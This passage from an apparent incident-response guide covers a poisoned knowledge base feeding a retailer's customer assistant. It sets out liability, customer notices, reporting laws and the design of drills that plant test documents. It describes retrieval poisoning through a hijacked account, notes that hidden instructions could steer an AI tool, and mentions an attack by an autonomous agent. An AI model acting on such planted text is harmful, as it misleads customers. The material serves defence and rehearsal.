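About one customer an hour acted on the claim during the exposure window. At that rate, about 17 more would act on it over 16 hours, and each would pay the £4.95 return charge, for a total of about £84. If one in 20 people who receive a needless notice phones the company, and a call costs £5 to answer, the 920 needless notices would cost £230. The retailer should therefore wait, especially since few people post parcels overnight.

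But if the logs are incomplete and a firm list would take a week, it is better to write early and describe the list as provisional. During that week, up to about 175 more customers could act on the false information, at a cost of about £870. The pharmacy with the false painkiller dose should contact people as soon as it has any list, by phone where it can, because one poisoned customer is worse than any number of unnecessary calls.

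The retailer can also correct the claim without a list. From 15:00 on 10 March, it can put a correction in the assistant's fixed reply and on the returns form, where customers will see it just before they pay. The form could include a box to tick if the assistant had promised a free return. The correction also reaches people the list would miss, including those who chatted without signing in. If 180 of the 1,230 did so and left no contact details, the retailer can write to only the other 1,050.

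### Whether to honour the false promise

Before writing to these customers, the company must decide whether to give them the free returns that its assistant promised. The Air Canada case shows how one tribunal calculated what a company owed for a false answer.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that they could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to had the opposite rule. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Moffatt had proved the five things the claim required: a duty of care, a misleading statement, negligence, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. The tribunal called the airline's suggestion that it was not liable for its chatbot "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why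 customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

The tribunal aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 in Canadian dollars for two flights that would have cost $979.48 at the bereavement rate, so the tribunal awarded the difference, $650.88. Interest and fees raised the total to $812.02. Air Canada asked to deduct a $200 coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture, but the tribunal refused because nothing showed that Moffatt had accepted it. The retailer should therefore refund the charge instead of sending a voucher.

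The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, went further in May 2026, when it ruled on a chatbot that had wrongly described two doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The clinic, Aesthetify, argued that the database behind the chatbot contained only accurate texts. In the judgment, published by the claimant, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the court still treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own commercial conduct. It also rejected the argument that consumers know chatbots make mistakes, and found that many of them place particular trust in a computer's answer.

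Aesthetify switched the chatbot off as soon as the consumer association complained, then changed its instructions and filtered its output. The court took this as evidence that the company could control the chatbot. The repair didn't end the case, because Aesthetify had refused to sign an undertaking with a penalty for any repetition. A company that fixes its assistant within the hour may therefore still lose if it doesn't deal with the legal demand. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final in June 2026, and an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice was allowed.

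Later that month, a regional court in Munich held a search engine operator directly liable for false claims about companies in its AI-generated overviews (LG München I, 2026). The court treated the overviews as the operator's own content.

A Chinese court reached a different result. According to Sixth Tone, an AI system invented a university campus, told a user named Liang that it would compensate him if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue. He did, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim because an AI cannot make a legally binding promise by itself and the developer hadn't authorised it to make one. Gowling WLG reports that the January 2026 judgment is final and that Chinese courts now ask whether the provider was at fault. But the case concerned a general AI service, not a shop's assistant answering questions about the shop's own prices. Moffatt also had to prove only a careless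 statement that caused a loss, not a binding promise.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar US ruling as of June 2026. The firm notes that California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but lets them present evidence about foreseeability and other people's fault.

None of these cases involved an attacker, and a company whose knowledge base was poisoned has arguments that Air Canada and Aesthetify lacked. It could claim that it took reasonable care and that a criminal got past its safeguards. The Hamm court distinguished a company's own conduct from a third party's, where the company's liability depends on what it could reasonably have prevented. It is unclear whether a court would apply this distinction to poisoned text. The argument is also much weaker for any false answer the assistant gives after the complaint.

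The retailer doesn't need to find out who relied on the answer, because for a £4.95 charge that would cost more than paying everyone. Refunding the 230 customers who acted costs at most £1,138.50, if each paid for one return, and giving all 1,230 a free return costs £6,088.50. National Magazine quotes the lawyer Barry Sookman, who asked whether Air Canada would have been better off settling.

The company should limit the offer to orders placed before the notice, so that nobody can place new ones to exploit it, and should exclude accounts connected to the attacker. If the false promise had been a £2,000 television for £1, the company could instead repay what customers lost by relying on it, such as a delivery fee. If the promise was dangerous, as with the pharmacy's dose, the company has nothing to honour, but it owes help and compensation.

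### Two notices

The team sends the first notice to the 1,050 customers who received the false claim and left contact details, filling in the date of each customer's chat from the session records.

> **Returns cost £4.95: a correction to what our assistant told you**
>
> On [date], our online assistant told you that all returns are free. That was wrong, and we're sorry. A return costs £4.95. Because of our mistake, returns are free until 30 April for anything you ordered before 11 March. If you have paid for a return since that chat, we will refund the charge to your original payment method by 25 March, and you don't need to do anything. If you haven't sent your order back yet, you can sign in as usual and choose "Return an item". We have removed the charge. Someone had changed our returns pages without permission, and we have corrected them. We will never ask for your password or card number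 about this. If you have a question, you can call the number on your order confirmation.

The second notice is for people who may have received the claim. The company shows it on the returns page and in the chat window, and emails it to any customer whose session records are incomplete.

> **Returns cost £4.95. Our online assistant may have told you otherwise.** Between 1 and 10 March, it wrongly told some customers that returns were free. We can't tell whether you were one of them. If you didn't ask the assistant about returns, you can ignore this message. If it told you that returns were free, you can sign in to your account by 30 April, choose "Assistant correction" and enter your order number. You don't need a screenshot. If you have already paid for a return, we will refund the charge within 14 days. If you haven't sent your order back yet, we will make the return free, as long as you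 ordered before 11 March.

Neither notice contains a link, because an unexpected email about a refund looks like a scam and the attacker could send a copy of it. The notices also don't promise that customers' data is safe, which the company should do only after checking everything the hijacked account could open.

Each notice gives the true price before or right next to the false claim. This helps people who read only the first line, and if the assistant later indexes the notice, a chunk cut from it is likely to include the correction.

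### Which reporting laws apply

Meghnagi and colleagues recommend that, within the first 30 days of building a response programme, organisations map each AI system to the notification laws that apply to it. A scenario in which the retailer also sells in the EU and has shares listed in the United States would test the main laws.

| Law | Who must report, and how fast | A poisoned returns page | One fact changed |
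|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Companies that control personal data: 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | No, because the pages contain no personal data | The attacker also read or altered customer files: probably yes |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors: a warning in 24 hours, a notification in 72 hours, a final report a month later | No, because a shop selling its own goods is not in a listed sector | A hospital's assistant gives false doses: yes, if serious harm is possible |
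| DORA, Article 19 | Financial firms: 4 hours after classing an incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | No, because the retailer is not a financial firm | A hijacked account at a bank: possibly |
| US securities rule, Form 8-K Item 1.05 | Listed companies: four business days after deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material | No, because about £6,000 would not matter to investors | A leak of millions of customer records: probably yes |
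| CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure: 72 hours after reasonably believing that a covered incident occurred, once the final rule applies | Very unlikely, because the incident is not substantial | A hospital loses the use of its clinical systems: probably yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems: normally 15 days, or less for a death or a critical infrastructure failure | No, because the assistant is not high-risk | An emergency triage system causes serious injury: yes, once the high-risk rules apply |

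Under the GDPR, the hijacked account matters more than the pages because the attacker could read whatever the employee could read. If the team discovers at 17:00 on 10 March that the account had opened customers' complaint files, the company has until 17:00 on 13 March to report the breach, because the 72 hours start when it is reasonably certain that one occurred. The company can send details in stages, and it must keep an internal record even of breaches that it doesn't report. If the risk to customers is high, Article 34 also requires the company to tell them, in a notice with more detail than the two above. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, but 72 hours is the figure to plan for until a change becomes law.

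NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, works through national laws, so the details vary by country. It covers online marketplaces, so the retailer would be covered if it let other firms sell on its site. It would have to report a false returns policy only if that counted as a significant incident, which generally means severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others.

DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for finance, has applied since January 2025. A false page about a bank's fees might not be a major incident by itself. But malicious access to the bank's systems can make an incident major if the access may lead to data losses, which include damage to the data's integrity. A bank must tell its customers about a major incident that affects their money.

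The US securities rule gives a company four business days to disclose an incident after deciding that it is material. The deadline doesn't run from discovery, but the company can't delay the decision unreasonably. Banking associations asked the regulator in May 2025 to withdraw the requirement, so counsel should confirm that it is still in force.

CIRCIA, a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, requires reports only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA moved its target for that rule from October 2025 to May 2026, and companies should check CISA's page for the current status. Large retailers may be covered, because the US government counts retail as part of the commercial facilities sector and the 2024 proposed rule covered larger companies in every critical infrastructure sector.

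Article 73 of the AI Act is the easiest to get wrong because the Act's timetable has changed. Older guidance, such as the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), gives August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, later amended *Article 113*, which keeps 2 August 2026 as the general start date but postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

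Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its formal start date didn't move. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply yet. This most naturally means that nobody has to report under it until December 2027, but that is an inference from the text, so a provider with a serious case should get legal advice. The Commission hadn't published its final guidance by July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

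### Sharing evidence with other defenders

The attacker may have tried the same thing elsewhere, and other companies can look for the traces if the retailer describes them.

| What to share | What others can do with it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Content hashes | Find exact copies of the text | Companies cut pages in different places, so include a hash of the planted passage as well as of each chunk |
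| Source addresses and devices | Search their sign-in records | A shared network may have innocent users |
| Accounts that the attacker created | Block them and check their edits | Leave out the name of the employee whose account the attacker hijacked |
| Phone numbers and links in the text | Find scam campaigns even when the wording changes | The retailer's false text contained none |
| The pattern of the attack | Search their own edit histories | A description that is too general matches ordinary edits |

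The pattern is probably the most useful detail to share in this case, because other companies are unlikely to have the retailer's exact wording. An engineer elsewhere can write a query from a description such as "An account that had never edited the returns pages changed three of them within minutes, each time to claim that a charge no longer applied."

The retailer can send this to its platform supplier, the national cyber response team and an information-sharing group for its industry, such as the Retail and Hospitality ISAC in the United States. MITRE also collects AI incidents and case studies for ATLAS. The Traffic Light Protocol is a standard set of labels for how widely recipients may share the information. Source addresses and account names can be personal data, which is one reason for the legal review.

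An incident may become public even if the company reports nothing. OECD's *German Court Holds Doctors Liable for AI Chatbot's False Medical Claims* (2026) is a public incident monitor's entry on the Aesthetify case, with an AI-generated summary. An accurate account from the company gives such databases a better source.

Publishing the poisoned text in full can spread it. If a blog post quotes a false returns policy under a retailer's name, an assistant that searches the web might retrieve the post when asked about that retailer's returns. If the text contains hidden instructions, a researcher's AI tool may follow them. Public reports of the incident should therefore paraphrase the claim and correct it in the same sentence. Researchers who need the exact wording can get it in an encrypted file with a warning.

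The retailer's own wiki carries the same risk. If an engineer writes up the incident there and pastes in the altered pages as evidence, the ingestion process could index the false policy again within the hour, this time from a trusted employee's account. The write-up belongs in a space that the ingestion process can't read.

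## Rehearsing the plan

The retailer's runbook assumes that the engineer on call can block a chunk in a minute, a deputy knows they are allowed to take command, the logs go back far enough, and a restore won't undo good edits. To check all of these before an attack, the company needs two kinds of rehearsal. In a tabletop exercise, the team talks through a scenario without touching any systems, which tests decisions and authority. In a live drill, the team runs the real queries, quarantines and restores, which tests whether the tools work.

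Most of NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) still applies. It distinguishes functional exercises, in which staff do their jobs in a simulated environment, from tests, which measure whether a system works. A live drill for a poisoned knowledge base has to exercise the staff and test the systems, because either the engineer or the logs could slow the search for affected sessions.

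The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter, with a different type of scenario each time. It also recommends hands-on drills that cover log analysis, containment and recovery, but doesn't suggest how often to hold them. For the retailer, one tabletop exercise on a poisoned knowledge base and two live drills a year would be reasonable, since its systems change more often than its chain of command.

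### Published exercises to borrow from

A company can build its exercise from existing materials. CISA (2023) offers more than 100 sample situation manuals on topics including ransomware and insider threats, each with a scenario, background information and discussion questions. It also provides an invitation, a slide deck, a feedback form and a template for the final report. The retailer could use the forms as they are and adapt the insider threat scenario, since a hijacked employee account raises many of the same questions.

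CISA has also run two tabletop exercises on AI incidents with companies and other governments. In the first, more than 50 AI experts spent four hours working through a simulated incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA described it as the US government's first such exercise with the private sector. The second tested a draft playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI.

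CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the exercises' aims, such as finding weaknesses in response plans and opportunities to share information. It says the lessons would go into the playbook, but it doesn't list them or report how well anyone performed. The exercises also focused on cooperation between organisations, whereas most of the retailer's decisions are internal.

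Nexus SecOps' *SC-023* is much closer to the retailer's case. In its fictional scenario, an employee who missed a promotion alters the documents that a customer assistant draws on. The exercise takes four to eight people three to four hours, and each of its four phases includes a technical question, a decision and a list of expected actions. Any exercise could usefully borrow its question about how the team would find the poisoned documents if the storage system had kept no old versions.

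The model answer needs checking before anyone uses it to judge a team. The fictional company starts a formal investigation on 10 March but doesn't roll back the documents until 12 March. The rollback covers 23 documents, although four of them contained only legitimate formatting changes. The company then notifies 12,400 users, but that figure was the number of *queries* that returned poisoned content. A facilitator could hand out this account at the end of an exercise and ask the team to find the mistakes.

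### Setting up the tabletop exercise

Grance and colleagues estimate that a tabletop exercise takes two to eight hours to run and at least a month to plan. A facilitator leads the discussion and a data collector records it, and both should know the plan thoroughly. Grance and colleagues recommend a short scenario, because people given a long one tend to spend their time picking it apart. They also suggest seating people away from their usual teammates.

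They advise running separate exercises for senior and operational staff before a joint one. The retailer's script puts both groups in one room because most of its decisions need more than one department. A company whose staff have never practised can first hold a shorter session for each group.

The script below is for a rehearsal the retailer could have held in January, and it follows the opening of the March attack. Six people take part: the incident commander, a deputy, the AI engineer, the head of returns policy, legal counsel, and the head of customer service, who also deals with the press. The facilitator plays everyone else. Participants bring the runbook, and counsel also brings the contract with the platform supplier.

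### A two-hour script

The facilitator spends the first ten minutes explaining the rules and reading the scenario aloud: "Our assistant answers customers from a store of 40,000 documents. It is 14:00 on a Tuesday. The incident commander is on a flight and lands at 16:00." The commander must then stay silent until the scenario reaches 16:00.

The facilitator hands out the following messages at fixed times. Grance and colleagues recommend writing down each message's arrival time, sender, recipient, delivery method and wording in advance.

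| Minute | Scenario time | Sender, recipient and means | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Tuesday 14:00 | A customer phones the head of customer service | "I paid £4.95 to send back a coat. Your assistant told me all returns were free, and I have a screenshot." |
| 25 | Tuesday 14:40 | A call centre agent messages the head of customer service | "The assistant just told someone our kettles have a five-year guarantee. It's two years." |
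| 40 | Tuesday 16:00 | A colleague in IT emails the AI engineer | "The retrieval log only goes back seven days, and the system deletes the oldest hour every hour. The returns pages changed nine days ago." |
| 55 | Tuesday 17:30 | A journalist phones the head of customer service | "I have three screenshots of your assistant promising free returns. Were you hacked? How many customers did it mislead? I publish at 18:30." |
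| 70 | Wednesday 09:00 | The platform supplier emails the AI engineer | "Our platform worked as designed. The fault is not on our side, so we are closing your ticket." |
| 85 | Wednesday 11:00 | The monitoring system alerts the AI engineer | "Match: 'all returns are free' in a live answer. Source chunk has a new identifier and a new hash." |
| 100 | None | The facilitator addresses everyone | "The exercise is over. What went well, and what would you change?" |

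Some facts stay hidden until someone asks for them. For example, only a team that asks who edited the guarantee page will learn that a second account changed it, from the same device as the account that changed the returns pages.

When the complaint arrives, the deputy should take command and declare a provisional incident. The engineer should block the cited chunk and freeze ingestion without waiting for proof of an attack. If everyone wants to wait for the commander to land, the company has no deputy in practice, even if the runbook names one. If someone offers to correct the wiki page immediately, the facilitator can ask how the team would prove what the page contained an hour ago.

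When the exercise introduces a wrong answer on another topic, the team should treat the two answers as possibly connected, find out who edited both pages, and decide whether to send questions about guarantees to staff as well. If the head of customer service logs the kettle problem separately, nobody in the company is looking at all the wrong answers together. A team that shuts down the whole assistant because of two false pages probably has no agreed rule for when to widen containment.

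**Seven days of logs.** The commander has just landed and needs a handover from the deputy, which should take no more than a minute or two. The team should then decide to place an immediate legal hold on log deletion. To add pressure, the facilitator announces every five minutes that another hour of logs has been deleted. If the team has to discuss who may order a hold or which command starts it, the runbook is missing that information. The team should also explain how it would cover the two days missing from the logs, for instance by replaying saved questions. A team that reports the sessions from the last seven days as the total has misunderstood what the log covers.

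One named person should reply to the journalist before 18:30. The reply should confirm that the assistant gave some customers wrong information, state the true charge and explain what those customers can do. It shouldn't include a number that the engineer hasn't confirmed or a promise that customer data is safe. The facilitator should ask to hear the statement read aloud, because writing one in an hour is much harder than saying "we'd put out a statement". If counsel can't approve anything until the next morning, the company needs wording approved in advance.

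The supplier may be right about its platform, and arguing about blame won't produce any evidence. The team should ask for the retrieval logs, a copy of the index and a list of accounts that wrote to it, and cite the contract clause that entitles the company to them. Counsel has three minutes to find that clause. If there isn't one, the company can fix that in January, which it probably couldn't do during an attack.

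When the poisoned text reappears in a new chunk during the exercise, the team should reopen the exposure window, block the chunk, and find out how the text returned. It may have come from a scheduled ingestion run, another copy of the index, or a summary that the assistant wrote. The team should also check whether its statement to the journalist is still true. If the engineer just quarantines the chunk and everyone moves on, the team has no rule for recognising that containment has failed.

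For each message, the data collector records the decision, who made it, how long it took and which page of the runbook the team used. A reasonable pass mark is that someone with the authority to decide makes the expected decision within ten minutes without a hint. The data collector should also record the reasons for each decision, because the team may find a better answer than the script's.

The company can make later exercises harder. SANS, which sells security training, suggests rehearsing two or more serious incidents in the same week. Adding a payment outage on the Wednesday morning of the retailer's exercise would show whether the AI engineer is also the only person who can fix the payment system.

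A tabletop exercise can't show whether an alert would reach anyone, because everyone is already in the room. SANS describes a July 2026 attack on a company by an autonomous AI agent, in which the alerts fired over a weekend at the wrong severity and nobody on call was paged. The retailer can check this separately by triggering a test alert late on a Saturday, without warning, and timing how long the right person takes to answer.

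### Designing the live drill

An engineer who says "I'd block that hash" at a tabletop exercise shows only that they know what the command should do, but the live drill requires them to run it.

The drill needs a controller who knows what is in the knowledge base and takes no part in the response. The controller plants harmless test documents, each containing a unique phrase, and keeps a sealed list of them. The responders receive one complaint and have to find all the planted documents.

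A suitable phrase for the retailer would be "The Marrowby kettle has a 37-month guarantee." The retailer sells no such kettle, so customers have no reason to ask about it, and the claim would do little harm if it leaked. Each planted text should concern a different invented product and use different wording, so that one search does not find them all.

Because the planted texts describe invented products, responders could find them all by looking for products that aren't in the catalogue. The controller can prevent this by adding 20 accurate documents about other invented products. A colleague who plays the document owner has a fact sheet for all 40 products and can tell responders which claims are true. The drill can then also show whether the team quarantines accurate documents, which is a separate weakness.

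The planted texts should also vary in how hard they are to find. Some can be new documents, and others can be copies of genuine pages with a false sentence added. A few should come from a second account, paraphrase another planted text or carry a forged date.

The retailer's drill uses 20 texts, four for each of five ingestion routes: wiki edits, files in a shared folder, resolved support tickets, crawled web pages and summaries written by the assistant.

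1. **Build the copy.** It should have the same ingestion process, index, cache, memory, logging and settings as the live system. Simulated tools replace the ones that issue refunds or send emails.
2. **Seal the list.** For each planted text, the controller records the wording, hash, route, account and time. The controller encrypts the file and gives its hash to the incident commander, so nobody can change the list after the drill begins.
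3. **Plant the texts.** Each text should go through its normal route. Writing all 20 straight into the index would be quicker, but it wouldn't test whether the ingestion record works. The web pages can sit on a private server that only the copy's crawler can reach.
4. **Make some good edits.** The controller adds 40 legitimate changes after the first planted text, so the restore has something to lose.
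5. **Generate the sessions.** Software plays the customers in 5,000 sessions over several days. Some customers ask questions that lead to the planted texts, some repeat earlier questions so that the cache answers them, and most ask about something else. The controller checks that every planted text has reached at least one customer.
6. **Report one complaint.** The clock starts when customer service receives it. The simulated customers keep asking questions, because if they stopped, containment would appear to work no matter what the responders did.
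7. **Respond.** The team contains the attack, finds the texts, lists the affected sessions and restores the copy, following the runbook.
8. **Open the list.** The controller compares it with what the team found.

The controller also needs a record of affected sessions that doesn't depend on the logs being tested. Otherwise, a session missing from the logs would also be missing from the answer key, and the team would get full marks without finding it. The simplest solution is to have the software that simulates customers save every answer it receives, including cached ones. In this drill, a session is affected if its answer contains a planted false claim.

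### Safeguards and a stop rule

Real users should never see misleading test content, so the rehearsal copy should have its own passwords and network, with no route to live customers. The sessions should use invented names and orders. The controller should test the copy's separation from the live system with one document before planting the others.

Grance and colleagues recommend letting any member of the test team stop a test immediately if it endangers people or data or threatens serious disruption. At the retailer, anyone should stop the drill if a marked phrase appears in a real session, the copy contacts an outside service, the live assistant slows down or a real incident begins. Nobody should have to justify a stop that turns out to be unnecessary, since repeating a drill takes only time.

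After the drill, the controller searches the live system for every phrase and hash on the sealed list. The search should cover source documents, the index, the cache, memories, snapshots and developers' test questions, because a forgotten test document could waste hours of the team's time in a real incident a year later. The controller then deletes the copy and the test accounts. Like any incident write-up, the report on the drill should be stored where the ingestion process can't read it.

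### When to drill on the live system

Grance and colleagues favour testing on operational systems where feasible, but accept a copy when the test might disrupt operations. For a poisoned knowledge base, the copy should be the default. A drill on the live system is justified only if the team has already passed the drill on a copy and still has a question that testing on the copy can't answer.

Rehearsing on a test copy can leave some questions unanswered. The platform supplier may not be able to provide a faithful copy. A copy with only one replica won't show whether a block reaches every replica in production. Restoring the full index may also take longer than restoring a smaller test version.

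For such a drill, the controller should plant documents that contain nothing false and that only test accounts can retrieve. "The spring drill folder is cerulean" is easy to recognise, and it would puzzle but not mislead a customer who somehow saw it. The team can restore a snapshot into a new collection beside the live one without switching customers over to it. The supplier and the help desk need to know about the drill beforehand, and the retailer should avoid its busiest weeks. Planned maintenance is a good time for the drill, since the engineer may be restoring a backup or rebuilding the index anyway.

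### Measures and pass marks

The company should set its pass marks before the drill, because afterwards people will be tempted to accept whatever happened as good enough. The first three pass marks in the table come from the runbook's deadlines. The results are from the invented retailer's drill on 3 and 4 February.

| Measure | How the controller calculates it | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
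| Time to contain | From the complaint until the last answer containing the reported claim | 30 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to the first list of sessions | From the complaint until the team hands over a first list | 8 hours | 5 hours 40 minutes |
| Time to the final list | From the complaint until the team signs the list | 24 hours | 22 hours |
| Planted texts found | Texts found, divided by texts planted | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 (85%) |
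| Affected sessions found | Affected sessions on the final list, divided by all affected sessions | 95% | 412 of 450 (92%) |
| Sessions wrongly included | Unaffected sessions on the final list, divided by all sessions on it | At most 10% | 30 of 442 (7%) |
| Restore time | From the order to restore until the restored copy passes its tests | 4 hours | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| Legitimate changes lost | Good edits missing after the restore | 0 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

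Time to contain ends when the system gives its last false answer, not when the engineer reports that the block is on, because a cache or replica may still serve the poisoned claim.

The team has to consider the share of affected sessions it found together with the share of its list that was wrong. It could find every affected session by listing all 5,000 sessions, but then 91% of the list would be wrong. At the retailer, 7% of the list was wrong.

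The right pass marks depend on the harm. Missing 5% of the 1,230 customers misinformed in the March attack would leave about 60 people with the wrong idea about a £4.95 charge. The pharmacy with the false painkiller dose couldn't accept a 5% miss rate, and should be willing to include many more people unnecessarily to avoid it.

### What one drill can prove

Finding 17 of 20 texts doesn't mean that the team would find 85% of the texts in a real attack. One standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed share p out of n cases, it runs between

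(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.85 and n = 20, the interval is roughly 64% to 95%. The team may miss a third of all poisoned texts, or only one in 20. Even a perfect score of 20 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate of about 84%. To be 95% confident that it finds at least 95% of planted texts, the team would have to find 59 out of 59.

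A pass mark of 19 out of 20 is therefore a rough guide. A team with a 95% chance of finding each text would still fail about one drill in four, while a team with an 85% chance would pass about 18% of the time. A single drill is not enough to certify the plan, but it can reveal specific faults, which are usually more useful than the score.

At the retailer, the team found every text from four of the five routes but only one of the four that came through resolved support tickets. If the three misses had been random, the chance of all of them coming through the same route would have been less than 2%, so there was probably something wrong with how the company recorded tickets.

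The 450 affected sessions aren't independent tests, because a team that misses one text also misses every session affected only by that text. The session figures are therefore less precise than they would be if the sessions were independent. Of the 38 missed sessions, 26 had received claims only from the three missed tickets, and the other 12 had received cached answers that nobody had searched for.

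The share of listed sessions that were actually affected may also be lower in a real incident. The drill affected 450 of 5,000 sessions (9%), while the March attack misinformed customers in 1,230 of about 92,000 (1.3%). In the drill, the team wrongly listed 30 of the 4,550 unaffected sessions. If it made mistakes at the same rate in March, it would wrongly list about 600 sessions and correctly list about 1,130, so 65% of the list would be correct. The controller should therefore report the raw counts as well as the percentages.

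### Do exercises improve real responses?

The advice to run exercises comes mainly from experience and reasoning. Grance and colleagues argue that exercises reveal gaps in plans and training, which is plausible and easy to confirm at the retailer. If a drill reveals an empty field in the ingestion record, the team clearly has something worth fixing. It is harder to show that rehearsed teams handle real attacks better than unrehearsed ones.

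In the July 2026 incident that SANS describes, the attacking agent issued about 20,000 commands, and the company had to replace every credential and rebuild a third of its environment. The company told other security leaders in a debrief that its response was mostly the standard playbook, carried out faster. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that familiar procedures can still work under unusual pressure. A simple test might have caught the failure to page anyone.

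But this is one company's account of its own response, summarised by an organisation that sells training. It doesn't compare the company with a similar one that had practised less. Even a comparison of many companies would be hard to interpret, because those that hold regular exercises probably also have more staff and better logs.

Improving scores from one drill to the next are also weak evidence, because the team may be learning how this controller hides texts. Changing the controller, routes and wording each time makes this less likely, but it also makes the scores harder to compare.

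The retailer can collect better evidence from its own honest mistakes. Eventually, someone will put a wrong price on a page, and the assistant will repeat it to customers. The team can then block the text, list the affected sessions and correct the page, using the same measures as in the drill. If the team found 92% of affected sessions in the drill, but customers keep reporting sessions it missed after the pricing mistake, the drill was too easy. These cases test the company's own procedures on events that no controller designed, though a handful of them won't settle whether exercises work in general.

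### Turning a failed measure into a fix

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a review within one to two weeks, with an owner and a deadline for each action. Grance and colleagues say management should hear about critical lapses immediately, before the full report is ready. For each failed measure, the retailer writes down the cause, the repair and a test that could show the repair hasn't worked.

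| Failed measure | Cause | Fix, owner and date | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 texts found | The ingestion record left the author and batch fields empty for resolved tickets | AI engineer fills both fields for new and existing tickets by 13 February | 17 February: check the fields on every indexed ticket, then plant and find four new ones |
| 412 of 450 sessions found | 26 sessions depended on the missed tickets, and nobody searched the cache for the other 12 | AI engineer adds the cache query to the runbook by 6 February | 17 February: a different engineer follows the runbook on 50 new affected sessions, ten of them cached |
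| 2 of 40 legitimate changes lost | The list of changes to restore left out two edits made after ingestion froze | Head of returns policy compares the list with the wiki's history before each restore, from 6 February | 18 February: restore the copy again with ten new edits, half of them made during the freeze |

Checking the fields on every ticket is more convincing than finding four new test tickets, because even a team that finds only half of such tickets would find all four about one time in 16. Having another engineer run the cache query also shows whether the instructions are clear to someone who didn't write them.

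If a fix misses its date, the incident commander should choose a temporary measure or formally accept the risk. For example, the retailer could stop indexing resolved tickets until their records are complete. Simply moving the date leaves a known fault that an attacker might find.

Some changes can make the results of a successful drill out of date. Grance and colleagues recommend new exercises after organisational changes and updates to the plan, and note that high staff turnover may call for more frequent tests. A runbook for poisoned knowledge bases also needs new tests after technical changes, but most of these tests need to repeat only a small part of the drill.

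| Change | What may stop working | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New ingestion route | Provenance records, and the freeze on ingestion | Plant four texts through the route, find them, and check that the freeze stops a fifth |
| New embedding model or chunk size | Replays of old questions, and restores from old snapshots | Restore an old snapshot and replay a known set of questions |
| New reranker, prompt trimming or answer cache | The list of affected sessions | Generate 50 sessions with known results and run the queries |
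| New memory or tools | The search for copies, and the controls that suspend actions | Plant one false claim and follow it into memories and simulated actions |
| New database or platform supplier | Almost everything | Repeat the full drill before customers use the system |
| Shorter log or snapshot retention | Evidence from the start of an attack | Look for a session and a snapshot from the oldest date the plan relies on |
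| New commander, deputy or engineer on call | Authority, access and paging | Send a test alert and have the new person block one text in the copy |

In late February, three weeks after the retailer's drill, somebody began trimming long prompts. The rule in the table required a test with 50 sessions before that change went live. Engineers are unlikely to remember such a rule, so the checklist for every release should include the question "Does this change how we find, contain or restore text?" and name the person responsible for answering it.
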